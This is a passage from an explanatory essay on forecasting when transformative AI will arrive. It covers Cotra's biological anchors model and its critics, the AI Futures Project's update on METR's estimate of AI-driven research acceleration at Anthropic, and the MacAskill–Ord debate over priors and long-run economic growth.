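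The difference affects near-term forecasts, because Kokotajlo thought developers might gain about the first six of those orders of magnitude by 2030. For example, a forecaster might give a 20% probability to a requirement of up to six extra orders of magnitude, 40% to seven to twelve, and 40% to more than twelve. Bayes' theorem can support either answer, depending on how probable the evidence was under each hypothesis.

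| What the forecaster learns | Probability of the evidence if the requirement is 0–6, 7–12 or over 12 | New credence in 0–6 | New credence in 7–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that the requirement is not above twelve | 1, 1, 0 | 33% | 67% |
| That current methods would work with twelve | ½, 1, 0 | 20% | 80% |
| That twelve is enough, by an argument that works almost as well for fewer | 1, ½, 0 | 50% | 50% |

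In the second row, suppose the 20% represents a breakthrough that would let advanced AI be built with little computing power, and that this breakthrough is independent of whether current methods scale. Even if the breakthrough is coming, there was only an even chance that current methods would turn out to work at twelve. The evidence therefore removes half of the low range as well as everything above twelve, and the credence in a low-compute route stays at 20%.

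One critic used a coin example to make this point and concluded that the right answer for the low range lay between no increase and a proportional increase. Kokotajlo accepted that readers had some idea of how the evidence bore on each hypothesis. He could still rely on the argument in the third row, that whatever makes twelve orders of magnitude look sufficient also makes eleven or ten look nearly sufficient, so a sensible distribution shouldn't drop sharply at twelve. He also thought that anyone who put more than 60% of their probability between seven and twelve orders of magnitude was overconfident.

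The critics were right that spreading probability proportionally over the surviving hypotheses is not a safe default. It is correct only when the evidence was equally probable under each of them, and a thought experiment about brute force provides little evidence about breakthroughs that need little computing power. Kokotajlo's smoothness argument justifies some increase in the probability of low requirements, but the size of that increase depends on how quickly the case that the extra computing power is enough weakens below twelve orders of magnitude, which neither side measured.

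### Whether the anchors constrain the answer

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected the whole method in 2021. The blogger Scott Alexander reviews his critique in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). Yudkowsky did not believe that the amount of computation used by brains or evolution shows how much an AI developer needs. He also expected AI methods to change too much to be described as steady gains in efficiency. For example, people couldn't build an aeroplane in 1900 but could in 1920, and a trend in the price of materials would not have predicted that change.

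This objection has some force because people can choose different values for Cotra's inputs. One forecaster changed each parameter in her spreadsheet to a value that seemed more accurate and got a median of about 2030. If the same framework can produce 2030 or 2050 depending on who chooses the inputs, then the answer depends mostly on their judgment.

Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021), accepted much of this criticism. Kokotajlo had compared Cotra's framework to a climate model, but Karnofsky thought the comparison failed, because climate scientists try to include every major factor and Cotra left out some that would almost certainly matter. He doubted that anyone would build transformative AI by the brute-force training she described. In his view, the model's use was to show which probabilities were hard to defend:

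| Date | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10–50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25–75% |
| 2100 | two thirds | one third to 90% |

The argument for the lower limits doesn't depend on knowing which anchor is right. Cotra projected that affordable computation would pass through most of the range of requirements during this century and reach even the evolution anchor by 2100. Someone who is very unsure how much computation is required therefore can't be confident that developers will fail to reach that amount. Anyone defending a long timeline needs a reason to think that the requirement is beyond even the largest anchors, or that something other than computation will hold AI back.

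Cotra put the chance that all her anchors were far too low at only 10%. If a sceptic raises that to 60% and shrinks the other weights in proportion, the probability of arrival falls from 47% to about 21% by 2050 and from 78% to about 35% by 2100. The 35% figure is only just inside Karnofsky's range. So the model rules out confidence in long timelines for people who think enough computation would probably produce advanced AI, but it is of little use to someone who doubts that.

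Yudkowsky's objection doesn't support a late arrival either. He expected advanced AI to arrive before Cotra's median date, because either deep learning would succeed quickly or researchers would find something better before the 2050s.

### Cotra's revision

In August 2022 Cotra moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040. She raised her probability of arrival by 2036 from 15% to 35%, and by 2050 from 50% to 60%. She also calculated the likelihood ratios these changes implied, which were about 3 for 2036 (the odds rose from 15/85 to 35/65) and 1.5 for 2050.

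Her most important reason was a change in what she thought AI would have to do. She had pictured a model that could do nearly all the work of a remote employee, especially in science. She now thought it would be enough to automate most of AI research, because research going ten times faster could complete ten years of remaining progress in one. A coding model also seemed less likely to need training over long horizons, which takes a lot of computing power, so she gave significant weight to a new anchor that amounted to scaling language models to roughly the size of a brain.

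Other reasons were new evidence or corrections. Deep learning had kept improving with scale, and some benchmark results had come sooner than forecasters predicted. She had also underestimated, by a factor of nearly ten, how much computation a dollar bought in 2020. Her threefold ratio therefore reflects both new observations and changes in how she thought about the problem, so someone who already thought that way in 2020 should have updated by less.

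Some evidence pointed toward a later arrival. Language models had found fewer commercial uses than Cotra expected, and DeepMind's Chinchilla study had shown that the most efficient training uses more data for a model of a given size than she had assumed. The more efficient method pushed her estimate later only because she took the model's size from the brain and then asked how much data a model of that size would need. Had she started from a target level of performance, the same finding would have implied an earlier arrival.

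Another reader noticed that Cotra's new figures implied an almost 4% chance per year of transformative AI arriving between 2036 and 2040, then only 1% per year in the 2040s. She replied that spending on AI was growing too fast to last, and that if the boom ended without transformative AI, the chance in any later year would be lower.

### The model's inputs after 2020

Nobody can score the model's final forecast yet, but forecasters can now check its inputs. In 2025 John Crox used data collected by Epoch AI to check the assumptions behind Cotra's model and a successor that Davidson published in 2023. Alexander based much of his assessment on the results.

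He thinks Cotra got most of the difficult parts right. AI has improved largely because developers have used more computation, and by early 2026 no new paradigm had replaced the one she started from. Her forecasts of spending and hardware prices were close. Her choice of anchors drew most of the criticism but mattered little, because the extreme ones roughly cancel out. Keeping only the anchor for a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result.

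Cotra's main error was to underestimate algorithmic progress. She expected efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, but it tripled every year. Single training runs also grew longer, which she had not modelled. Because of these and smaller underestimates, she forecast that effective compute, the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Gaining twelve orders of magnitude takes about 22 years at the slower rate and less than 12 at the faster one.

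Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Her chief source was the OpenAI image-recognition result that Davidson also used, in which the computing power needed to reach the same performance halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, since researchers can't optimise directly for a system nobody has built. Without that adjustment, her estimate would have been an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year, which would have corrected only part of the error. Later research found that measured progress differs by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks, and the image-recognition test was an easy one.

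When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's successor model, its median forecast moved from 2043 to about 2030. Astral Codex Ten presents this as a success for the framework, since correcting a couple of parameters brings it into line with current opinion. This is weaker support than it seems, because nobody yet knows whether current opinion is right, and people can identify a faulty parameter much more easily after the data arrive. The blogger Nostalgebraist did question the algorithmic forecast early on, but mainly to argue something else, that the model depended mostly on Moore's law, the long-running trend towards cheaper computing.

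The model was also overconfident. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research pointed out in 2022 that Cotra had used a very wide distribution for the training requirement but single values for the rates of algorithmic and hardware progress. The model therefore gave less than a 10% chance of arrival by the date that Alexander took to be the typical forecast in 2026. Using a range of growth rates would have given early dates more probability.

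Sarma and colleagues report that models based on computing power now have central estimates in the 2030s. A forecaster with a median before 2036 already falls outside the range Karnofsky could sympathise with in 2021, so Karnofsky's upper limit for 2036 has held up less well than his lower one. Sarma and colleagues also warn that compute-based models influence expectations and investment without the independent testing that climate and economic models receive. The AI Futures Project's successor to Cotra's model, described in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), keeps the idea of a required amount of effective compute but estimates that amount from the length of coding tasks AI systems can complete instead of from biology.

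## Updating on measured AI progress

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, makes the strongest current case for early arrival. Its members published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025 and revise a mathematical model of AI progress every few months. In November 2026 they moved their forecasts sharply earlier, mainly because of one report about one company. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) explains how they made the revision, so it is an unusually open example of conditioning on evidence.

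They forecast three milestones:

- An Automated Coder is an AI so useful for coding that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using it.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) goes further. With it, a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than employ a team of the world's best human researchers who had no AI.
- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, and could automate all white-collar work. Of the three, it is the closest to AGI.

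### How the AI Futures Model works

The original model started from a measurement called the time horizon. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of a software task by how long a human expert would take to complete it. An AI system's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds about half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a time horizon of about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's revised data, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, compared with threefold a year before 2024.

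Turning this trend into a date requires an estimate of how long a time horizon an Automated Coder would need. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo lowered his estimate from three years to one, at an 80% success rate, because Opus 4.6 impressed him. With his four-month doubling time, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* concedes that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does.

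The measurements have also become less reliable. METR has few tasks long enough to challenge the newest systems, so its 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues had concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

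Partly for these reasons, the authors added two other methods in August 2026. One extrapolates revenue. The other, which they prefer, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at leading AI companies. In its simplest form, it assumes that the uplift above 1 doubles at a constant rate:

uplift after t months = 1 + (uplift now − 1) × 2^(t/d)

where d is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The excess over 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. His starting value was a compromise between sources that disagreed widely. METR's experiments with software developers had found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, while the average answer in a survey of Anthropic's staff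 was 4.

In the full model, these methods set how much effective compute (computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) an Automated Coder requires. As effective compute grows, AI systems get better at coding and at research taste, which is skill in choosing experiments and learning from the results. A company with very fast programmers still has limited computing power for experiments, and better taste lets it make more progress with each one.

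Faster coding and better taste help the company find better algorithms, which raise effective compute and so improve the next AI systems. This feedback is why the model can produce very fast progress. But good ideas get harder to find and experiments take computing power, and both of these slow progress down. Since August the model has also simulated the training runs that a company needs before its AI benefits from a new algorithm, and this change made the fastest outcomes less likely.

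The August forecasts were still far apart. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder was November 2027 and Eli Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland also gave a 10% chance that one would not arrive until after October 2070.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Between August and October 2026, a small METR team spent eleven weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, staffing and AI use. METR published the findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

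The main public evidence is an index that Anthropic calculates in-house, following the Epoch Capabilities Index, by combining scores on many tests into one number. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *前OpenAI研究员改口*, reports that the index rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards. METR put the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one at 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

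METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. But AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help.

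Some of the evidence comes from models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the scores of the public models alone could be explained by a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with progress otherwise continuing at its earlier rate. A single jump would be much weaker evidence about 2027 than a lasting increase in speed. But the unreleased models' scores kept rising at the faster rate, which makes a single jump less plausible.

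### Keeping only the futures that match

Lifland and colleagues estimated from METR's findings that AI was speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7, which put reality about five months ahead of their *AI 2027* scenario. Crediting AI with 80% of an increase from 1 to 1.9 gives roughly this figure. Less than three months earlier, the group had published distributions from their model. Even the fastest, Kokotajlo's, put the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November 2026 below 4%.

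The model produces its forecasts by simulation. Each run draws a value for every uncertain parameter and then plays out one possible future. To condition on METR's finding, the authors kept the parameter distributions they already had and discarded every future in which AI's contribution in November 2026 did not match the estimate. The share of remaining futures with a given outcome is its posterior probability:

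P(SAR by date t | match) = futures that match and reach SAR by t / all futures that match

Out of 10,000 runs of Kokotajlo's version, fewer than 400 would have reached a speed-up of 1.7. Those few now determine the forecast.

The table shows the result beside the authors' simpler methods.

| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only futures with a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 (median) |
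| Research taste, extended in a straight line at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in software-research uplift per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| A simplified model by Davidson, if better software alone can sustain the feedback | Some time in 2027 |

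The filtered model gives the earliest date for two reasons. In the typical future that survives the filter, AI already has the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. The model also accounts for further automation speeding up progress, which most of the extrapolations leave out.

Adding a second condition, that AI's contribution in May 2026 had been 1.2-fold, moved the forecast later, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than in most of the futures that met the first condition.

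After considering all this, every author expected SAR to arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Their probabilities for TED-AI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. Before METR's report, Kokotajlo, who had the earliest forecast of the group, gave SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

Several of the methods depend on information from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. The automation forecast, for example, extends a trend that Anthropic estimated using ratings from its own models. In a September 2026 post, the company calculated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. If Anthropic is unusual, or its measurements are wrong, several rows of the table will be wrong for the same reason.

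### An illustration with two models

Invented numbers can show how an improbable observation can change a forecast this much. Suppose a forecaster gives 80% credence to a slow model of AI progress and 20% to a fast one. The observed speed-up had a 4% chance of happening by now under the slow model and a 40% chance under the fast one.

| | Prior | Probability of the observation | Prior × probability | Posterior |
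|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow model | 80% | 4% | 0.032 | 29% |
| Fast model | 20% | 40% | 0.080 | 71% |

Each posterior is that row's product divided by the sum of the two products, 0.112. The fast model gains credence because the observation was ten times as probable under it as under the slow model, even though the probability was below one half under both.

A likelihood ratio of ten would not bring everyone's probability above one half. Davidson's central estimate for AGI by 2036, recalculated for a world without AGI by 2025, was 4.6%. If the same ratio applied to that claim, it would raise the probability to about a third. The AI Futures forecasters could go past one half because they had already updated on several years of earlier progress.

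The example also assumes that the forecaster has observed the speed-up itself. In reality, people outside Anthropic have observed METR's estimate of it. Suppose METR would report a speed-up of this size with 80% probability if it had happened and 10% probability if it had not. The chance of seeing the report is then

slow model: 0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.1 = 12.8%

fast model: 0.40 × 0.8 + 0.60 × 0.1 = 38%

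The likelihood ratio falls from 10 to about 3, so the credence in the fast model rises to 43% instead of 71%. The ratio falls this far because, under the slow model, a mistaken report is three times as likely as a correct one. Even a fairly small chance of error matters a great deal when the reported event was improbable.

### Reasons to discount the estimate

Outsiders have little evidence for judging how likely METR is to be wrong. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The reasons for the 80% figure were also redacted,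 so readers have to take the most important input to the AI Futures calculation on trust.

METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models, and it disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from the company. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion about the split.

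Anthropic was not obviously exaggerating, since its public statements had been more cautious than its private ones. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company publicly described the speed-up in August as "not yet" a factor of two. In a private version of the same document, the company gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR also considered it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

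Anthropic's safety policy has a separate threshold for dramatic acceleration, which applies when the company observes or expects AI to double the rate of progress. On 10 November, the company announced in an amended securities filing that it had met this threshold. Its statement is weaker than METR's because it based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

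Evidence from other companies is mixed. When METR included models from all developers, the estimated acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its own AI progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed one new model's unusually high score to more computing power and organisational investment.

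The News International then reported an interview, published on 29 November, in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google DeepMind executive, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains. The October report deserves more weight because it included measurements, but progress since then could also explain part of the difference between the two accounts. The date of the first SAR depends only on the fastest company, so slower progress at Google DeepMind does not rule out the AI Futures forecast. But it does count against the idea that AI will necessarily accelerate a company's research if it writes most of the company's code.

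### How much faster researchers would have to work

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) sets out the calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She now works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

Suppose more computation and better algorithms each normally add one unit of growth in effective compute a year, for a total of two. To reach four units without faster growth in computation, algorithms must contribute three, triple their normal amount. Cotra allows for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it, and uses a range of two to three.

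Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two are equally important, a simple economic model makes the rate of discovery proportional to the square root of their product:

algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experimental computing power)

With the same computing power, doubling or tripling this rate takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra then raises the estimate because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, and arrives at a speed-up of perhaps ten times. She stresses that this is very uncertain, but Anthropic's staff have informally reported a figure of about twelve.

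Most of the other evidence points to smaller effects. In METR's early-2025 experiment, experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks when they used AI. A later experiment showed some speed-up, but METR (2026) considers it very weak evidence about the size of the gain. METR had cut the developers' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part, so the measured speed-up is probably too low.

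Staff surveys probably err in the other direction. Reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company's survey for its small sample and question framing, and noted that people find it hard to judge their own speed-up.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before 2025, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated from the same number that coding agents had at least doubled researchers' output, if the code was as good and as concise as before. Some of his colleagues disagreed.

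Given Cotra's calculation, someone who believes the staff reports will find that they fit METR's estimate well, but someone who finds a tenfold speed-up implausible has a reason to think that AI caused less than 80% of the acceleration.

Tadepalli (2026) argues for a smaller share on different grounds in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. METR ruled out faster growth in the computation used for training, but companies also use computation for experiments. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company would have had a strong incentive to give them more computing power to test their ideas. In his model, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying METR's 80% by 0.55 gives about 44%, consistent with his conclusion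 that AI's share is below half.

AI would still be indirectly responsible for some of the extra computing power. But the distinction matters for the forecast, because a company can't expand its data centres as quickly as it can run more copies of an AI researcher. If AI accounts for half of a doubling, it directly contributes at most about a 1.5-fold increase, and the authors should have kept a set of slower futures.

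### Where the model went wrong

The authors accept that their model failed, because it gave so little probability to the speed-up they now believe in. They examined whether they had chosen the wrong parameter values or left something out of the model's structure. One of their leading candidate explanations concerns coding by AI systems close to the Automated Coder level. They call the analysis highly preliminary and reached no firm conclusion.

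They also noticed that each extra point on the capability index must recently have multiplied AI's contribution to software research by a larger factor than before. A model that assumed a steadier relationship would have underestimated the recent acceleration even if it had forecast the capabilities correctly.

This uncertainty directly affects the February 2027 median. Discarding simulated futures can change the weight on each parameter value, but it can't add a mechanism the model lacks. The filter kept futures in which AI's research taste was already high, because only those could produce a 1.7-fold speed-up. If the speed-up actually happened because near-complete automation of coding helps more than the authors assumed, research taste may be lower than in the futures the filter kept, and SAR may be further away.

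To include this possibility in the earlier illustration, suppose the forecaster reserves 10% for an explanation outside both models, in which coding automation speeds up research once and further gains are slow. The remaining 90% is split in the same ratio as before, with 72% on the slow model and 18% on the fast one. If the observation also has a 40% chance under the outside explanation, the posteriors are about 20% for the slow model, 51% for the fast one and 28% for the outside explanation. The fast model still gains, but the forecaster now sees an almost even chance that the fast model's predictions about 2027 do not apply.

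FutureSearch, a forecasting group that contributed to the *AI 2027* forecasts, had earlier argued that slow real-world experiments would limit the feedback from AI to AI research. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR looked for such limits and found none that would clearly prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is evidence against FutureSearch's argument, though Anthropic redacted the analysis behind METR's finding.

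Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose estimates AI Futures uses, was also surprised. He had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz thought forecasters should have updated months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing an acceleration. But in *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he puts SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people have begun to treat superintelligence that year as the expected outcome.

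In half of the futures that passed the model's first filter, SAR exists by February 2027. If SAR does not exist by the end of that month, the authors will have to discard those futures too, under the same rule that moved the forecast to an earlier date.

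## The case for low probabilities

A forecaster who accepts METR's measurements and applies Bayes' theorem correctly can still reach a low probability by starting from a low enough prior. People who defend low probabilities usually reason this way. They think dramatic claims about the future deserve very little credence at first, and that suggestive arguments can't raise it much.

Karnofsky disagrees with people who assign low probabilities but describes their view clearly. He suggests that when people find a forecast "too wild" to believe, they usually have in mind a simple comparison that makes it look very unlikely. For example, founders sometimes expect their start-up to be the next Google, but there may be millions of start-ups, and almost none end up anything like Google. A founder therefore has to show what sets their start-up apart, and enthusiasm is not enough because founders of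 failed companies had it too.

### The most influential century

The best-known argument of this kind comes from the philosopher William MacAskill, who made it in a 2019 blog post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, and developed it in a 2020 paper, *Are we living at the hinge of history?* He was responding to a belief he found common among people concerned with the very long-run future, that the present is the most important time there will ever be. One reason people believe this is that they expect advanced AI to soon fix the course of civilisation permanently, according to its own goals or those of whoever controls it. MacAskill measures a time's influence by how much good someone could expect to do by spending a given amount of resources then instead of investing them for later.

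Only one century can be the most influential, and there may be many centuries. Karnofsky sets out the arithmetic before replying to the argument. Humans have existed for between 50,000 and 5 million years, depending on the definition of "human", or 500 to 50,000 centuries. If the future is about as long as the past, there will be 1,000 to 100,000 centuries in total. If each is equally likely to be the most influential, the prior for this one is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000.

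Karnofsky's own probability was 15–30%. Reaching 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, requires a likelihood ratio of 999/4, or about 250, if the prior is 1 in 1,000, and about 25,000 if the prior is 1 in 100,000.

MacAskill doubted that any argument about the future is that strong. Under certain assumptions, a clinical trial that just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance has a likelihood ratio of around 3. A ratio of 100 counts as "decisive". The case that AI will determine the future consists of informal arguments about events that have not happened, and few outsiders had examined it closely when he wrote. He saw little reason to give that case much more weight than he would give one good trial.

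MacAskill also estimated the ratio directly. People at a real turning point would almost certainly see signs of one, but people also saw such signs during the Reformation, the start of the Industrial Revolution and the two world wars. If the signs appear in even one ordinary century out of a hundred, the ratio is at most 100, which would raise a prior of 1 in 100,000 to only 1 in 1,000. His final figure was between 0.1% and 1%, though he said it felt "very made-up".

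A low prior alone doesn't make a claim suspicious. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards is extremely improbable, yet people believe the order they see dealt. If the cards come out sorted by suit and rank, however, people suspect that nobody shuffled the pack. MacAskill thinks people who conclude that they live at the most important moment in history should likewise suspect a mistake in their reasoning.

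All this limits forecasts of AI's arrival only indirectly. Karnofsky gives transformative AI a two-thirds chance of arriving by 2100. If it arrives, he gives at least a 50% chance that humans soon stop being the main force in world events. If that happens too, he gives at least a 50% chance that whatever replaces them can build a stable civilisation across the galaxy. Together these come to at least

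2/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/6, or about 17%

Someone who accepts MacAskill's upper figure of 1% has to divide this product by 17, but can keep the first number unchanged. Advanced AI could arrive this century without settling anything permanently, or it could settle a great deal in ways that nobody alive can influence.

### How far the replies close the gap

The philosopher Toby Ord replied in the comments on MacAskill's post that its conclusion depended mostly on the prior. He agreed that the evidence probably couldn't overcome that prior, but he thought the prior was wrong. If extinction or a permanent fixing of values happens early, it can't happen again later, so he argued that the probability should decline over time.

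For such events, Ord used Laplace's rule of succession, which Davidson later applied to AGI, and a variant that gives half the probability. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries without such an event, so the chance of one this century is about 1 in 2,000 under Laplace's rule, or 1 in 4,000 under the variant. Ord then measured history in lives instead of years. About a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, which raises the prior to 5%, or 2.5% under the variant.

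| Prior for this century | Likelihood ratio needed to reach 20% | Posterior after a ratio of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 25,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 250 | 9% |
| 1 in 40 (Ord's variant) | 9.8 | 72% |
| 1 in 20 (Ord, using Laplace's rule) | 4.8 | 84% |

MacAskill objected that Laplace's rule gives the first human a 50% chance of being the strongest person ever, even if that person knows that billions will follow. It also gives different answers depending on whether history starts with mammals, *Homo sapiens* or computers. And if there will only ever be three people, their chances of being the most influential add up to three quarters:

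1/2 + (1/2 × 1/3) + (1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4) = 3/4

The missing quarter is the chance that none of the three lives through the event. Allowing for that makes sense for extinction, which may never happen, but not for being the most influential person, since somebody has to be. MacAskill pointed out that he and Ord were partly setting priors for different claims. Ord replied that the claims are closely connected, because a century that ended in extinction would very likely be among the most influential. MacAskill's prior would then imply almost no chance of extinction in the next century, even after considering the evidence, and Ord thought that conclusion was too strong.

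Ord's objection shows that nobody has to start from 1 in 100,000, but it doesn't establish 5%, because most of the increase comes from counting lives instead of centuries, which multiplies the prior by 100. Ord described his exact formula as mainly an illustration. MacAskill accepted that earlier generations should get more weight, but thought Ord gave them too much. Another commenter averaged over several simple patterns and estimated about a 2% chance that the most influential moment falls in the next ten centuries, or 0.2% per century.

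Karnofsky relies more on what is unusual about the present. He thinks it reasonable to expect humanity to launch a galaxy-wide civilisation within the next 1,000 centuries, which gives each century about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the decisive one. He admits that this is still about a hundred times lower than his own figures. But AI research is less than a century old, and the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history and can't keep growing at its current rate for more than about another 80 centuries.

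MacAskill considers rapid growth the strongest argument against his view. If output grew 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would reach 10¹⁹ times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy, so growth must slow before then. But even if the most influential century is certain to be one of the next 80, each has only about a 1.2% chance, and raising that to 20% still takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 20.

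The gap narrows further if fast growth ends sooner. If it lasts only from 1800 to 2200 and the most influential century falls within that period, each of the four centuries has a 25% chance of being the most influential. MacAskill thinks growth may well slow and takes this as a reason to expect humanity to stay on Earth for a long time, but it is also a reason to think the present is unusual.

The replies therefore reduce the required ratio from tens of thousands to between about 5 and 250. Good evidence about AI could supply a ratio of 5, but informal arguments could hardly supply 250. Where the ratio falls in that range depends on how long history and rapid growth will last, and measurements of AI systems provide little evidence about either.

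MacAskill has a second argument that doesn't depend on a prior. An educated European in 1600 who wanted to improve the distant future would have done better to leave money to people today, who know far more about science and have made moral progress. People in later centuries will probably know more still, so they should be more influential than anyone alive now. In *The Hinge of History Hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher Andreas Mogensen criticises both arguments and finds MacAskill's definition of influence ambiguous. Even if the second argument is good advice for donors, it isn't evidence about when AGI will arrive.

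### Two centuries of steady growth

Economists have better data for a sceptical prior. Davidson (2021) notes in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that income per person in the richest economies has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, with no sign of speeding up. If that trend continues to 2100, transformative AI in Cotra's sense, which requires tenfold faster growth, will not have arrived, however capable AI systems are by then.

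In the most comprehensive long-range survey Davidson could find, every expert gave at least a 90% probability that output per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100. But the survey gave them data only from 1900 onwards and included no questions about extreme outcomes.

The longer record looks very different. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, estimated world output back to 10,000 BCE and found that larger economies had tended to grow faster. In its simplest form, his model makes the growth rate depend on the level of output, Y:

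(1/Y) × dY/dt = aYᵇ

The parameter b describes how an economy's growth rate changes with its output. Growth is exponential if b is zero, but any positive b makes growth accelerate until output becomes infinite at a finite date. Roodman's projections imply that b is about 0.56, so each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by nearly half. After he added random shocks, the median date for infinite output was 2047, give or take 16 years.

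Output can't become infinite, so Roodman reads the date when his model says it will as a sign that the economy is unstable and could boom or collapse. His model also fits modern history poorly. It gave a low probability to growth as fast as the nineteenth century's, and growth since 1990 has been slower than it predicted. He recalls that in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues projected, apparently as a joke, that the world's population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth peaked in 1968 and has since halved.

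Davidson's explanation covers both the acceleration and its end. For most of history, new ideas increased output, higher output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. From about 1880, families in rich countries had fewer children as they became wealthier, so extra output no longer led to a larger population. Growth stopped accelerating soon afterwards. If AI could do the work of people, including research, extra output could pay for more AI systems, and the feedback between output and ideas would resume.

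This explanation weakens the sceptical prior because it gives a reason why growth has been steady and a condition under which that might change. It also answers the objection that 30% growth is far outside anything yet observed. By 1400 the world economy was growing at 0.3% a year, faster than ever before, and by 1900 the rate had risen tenfold to 3%.

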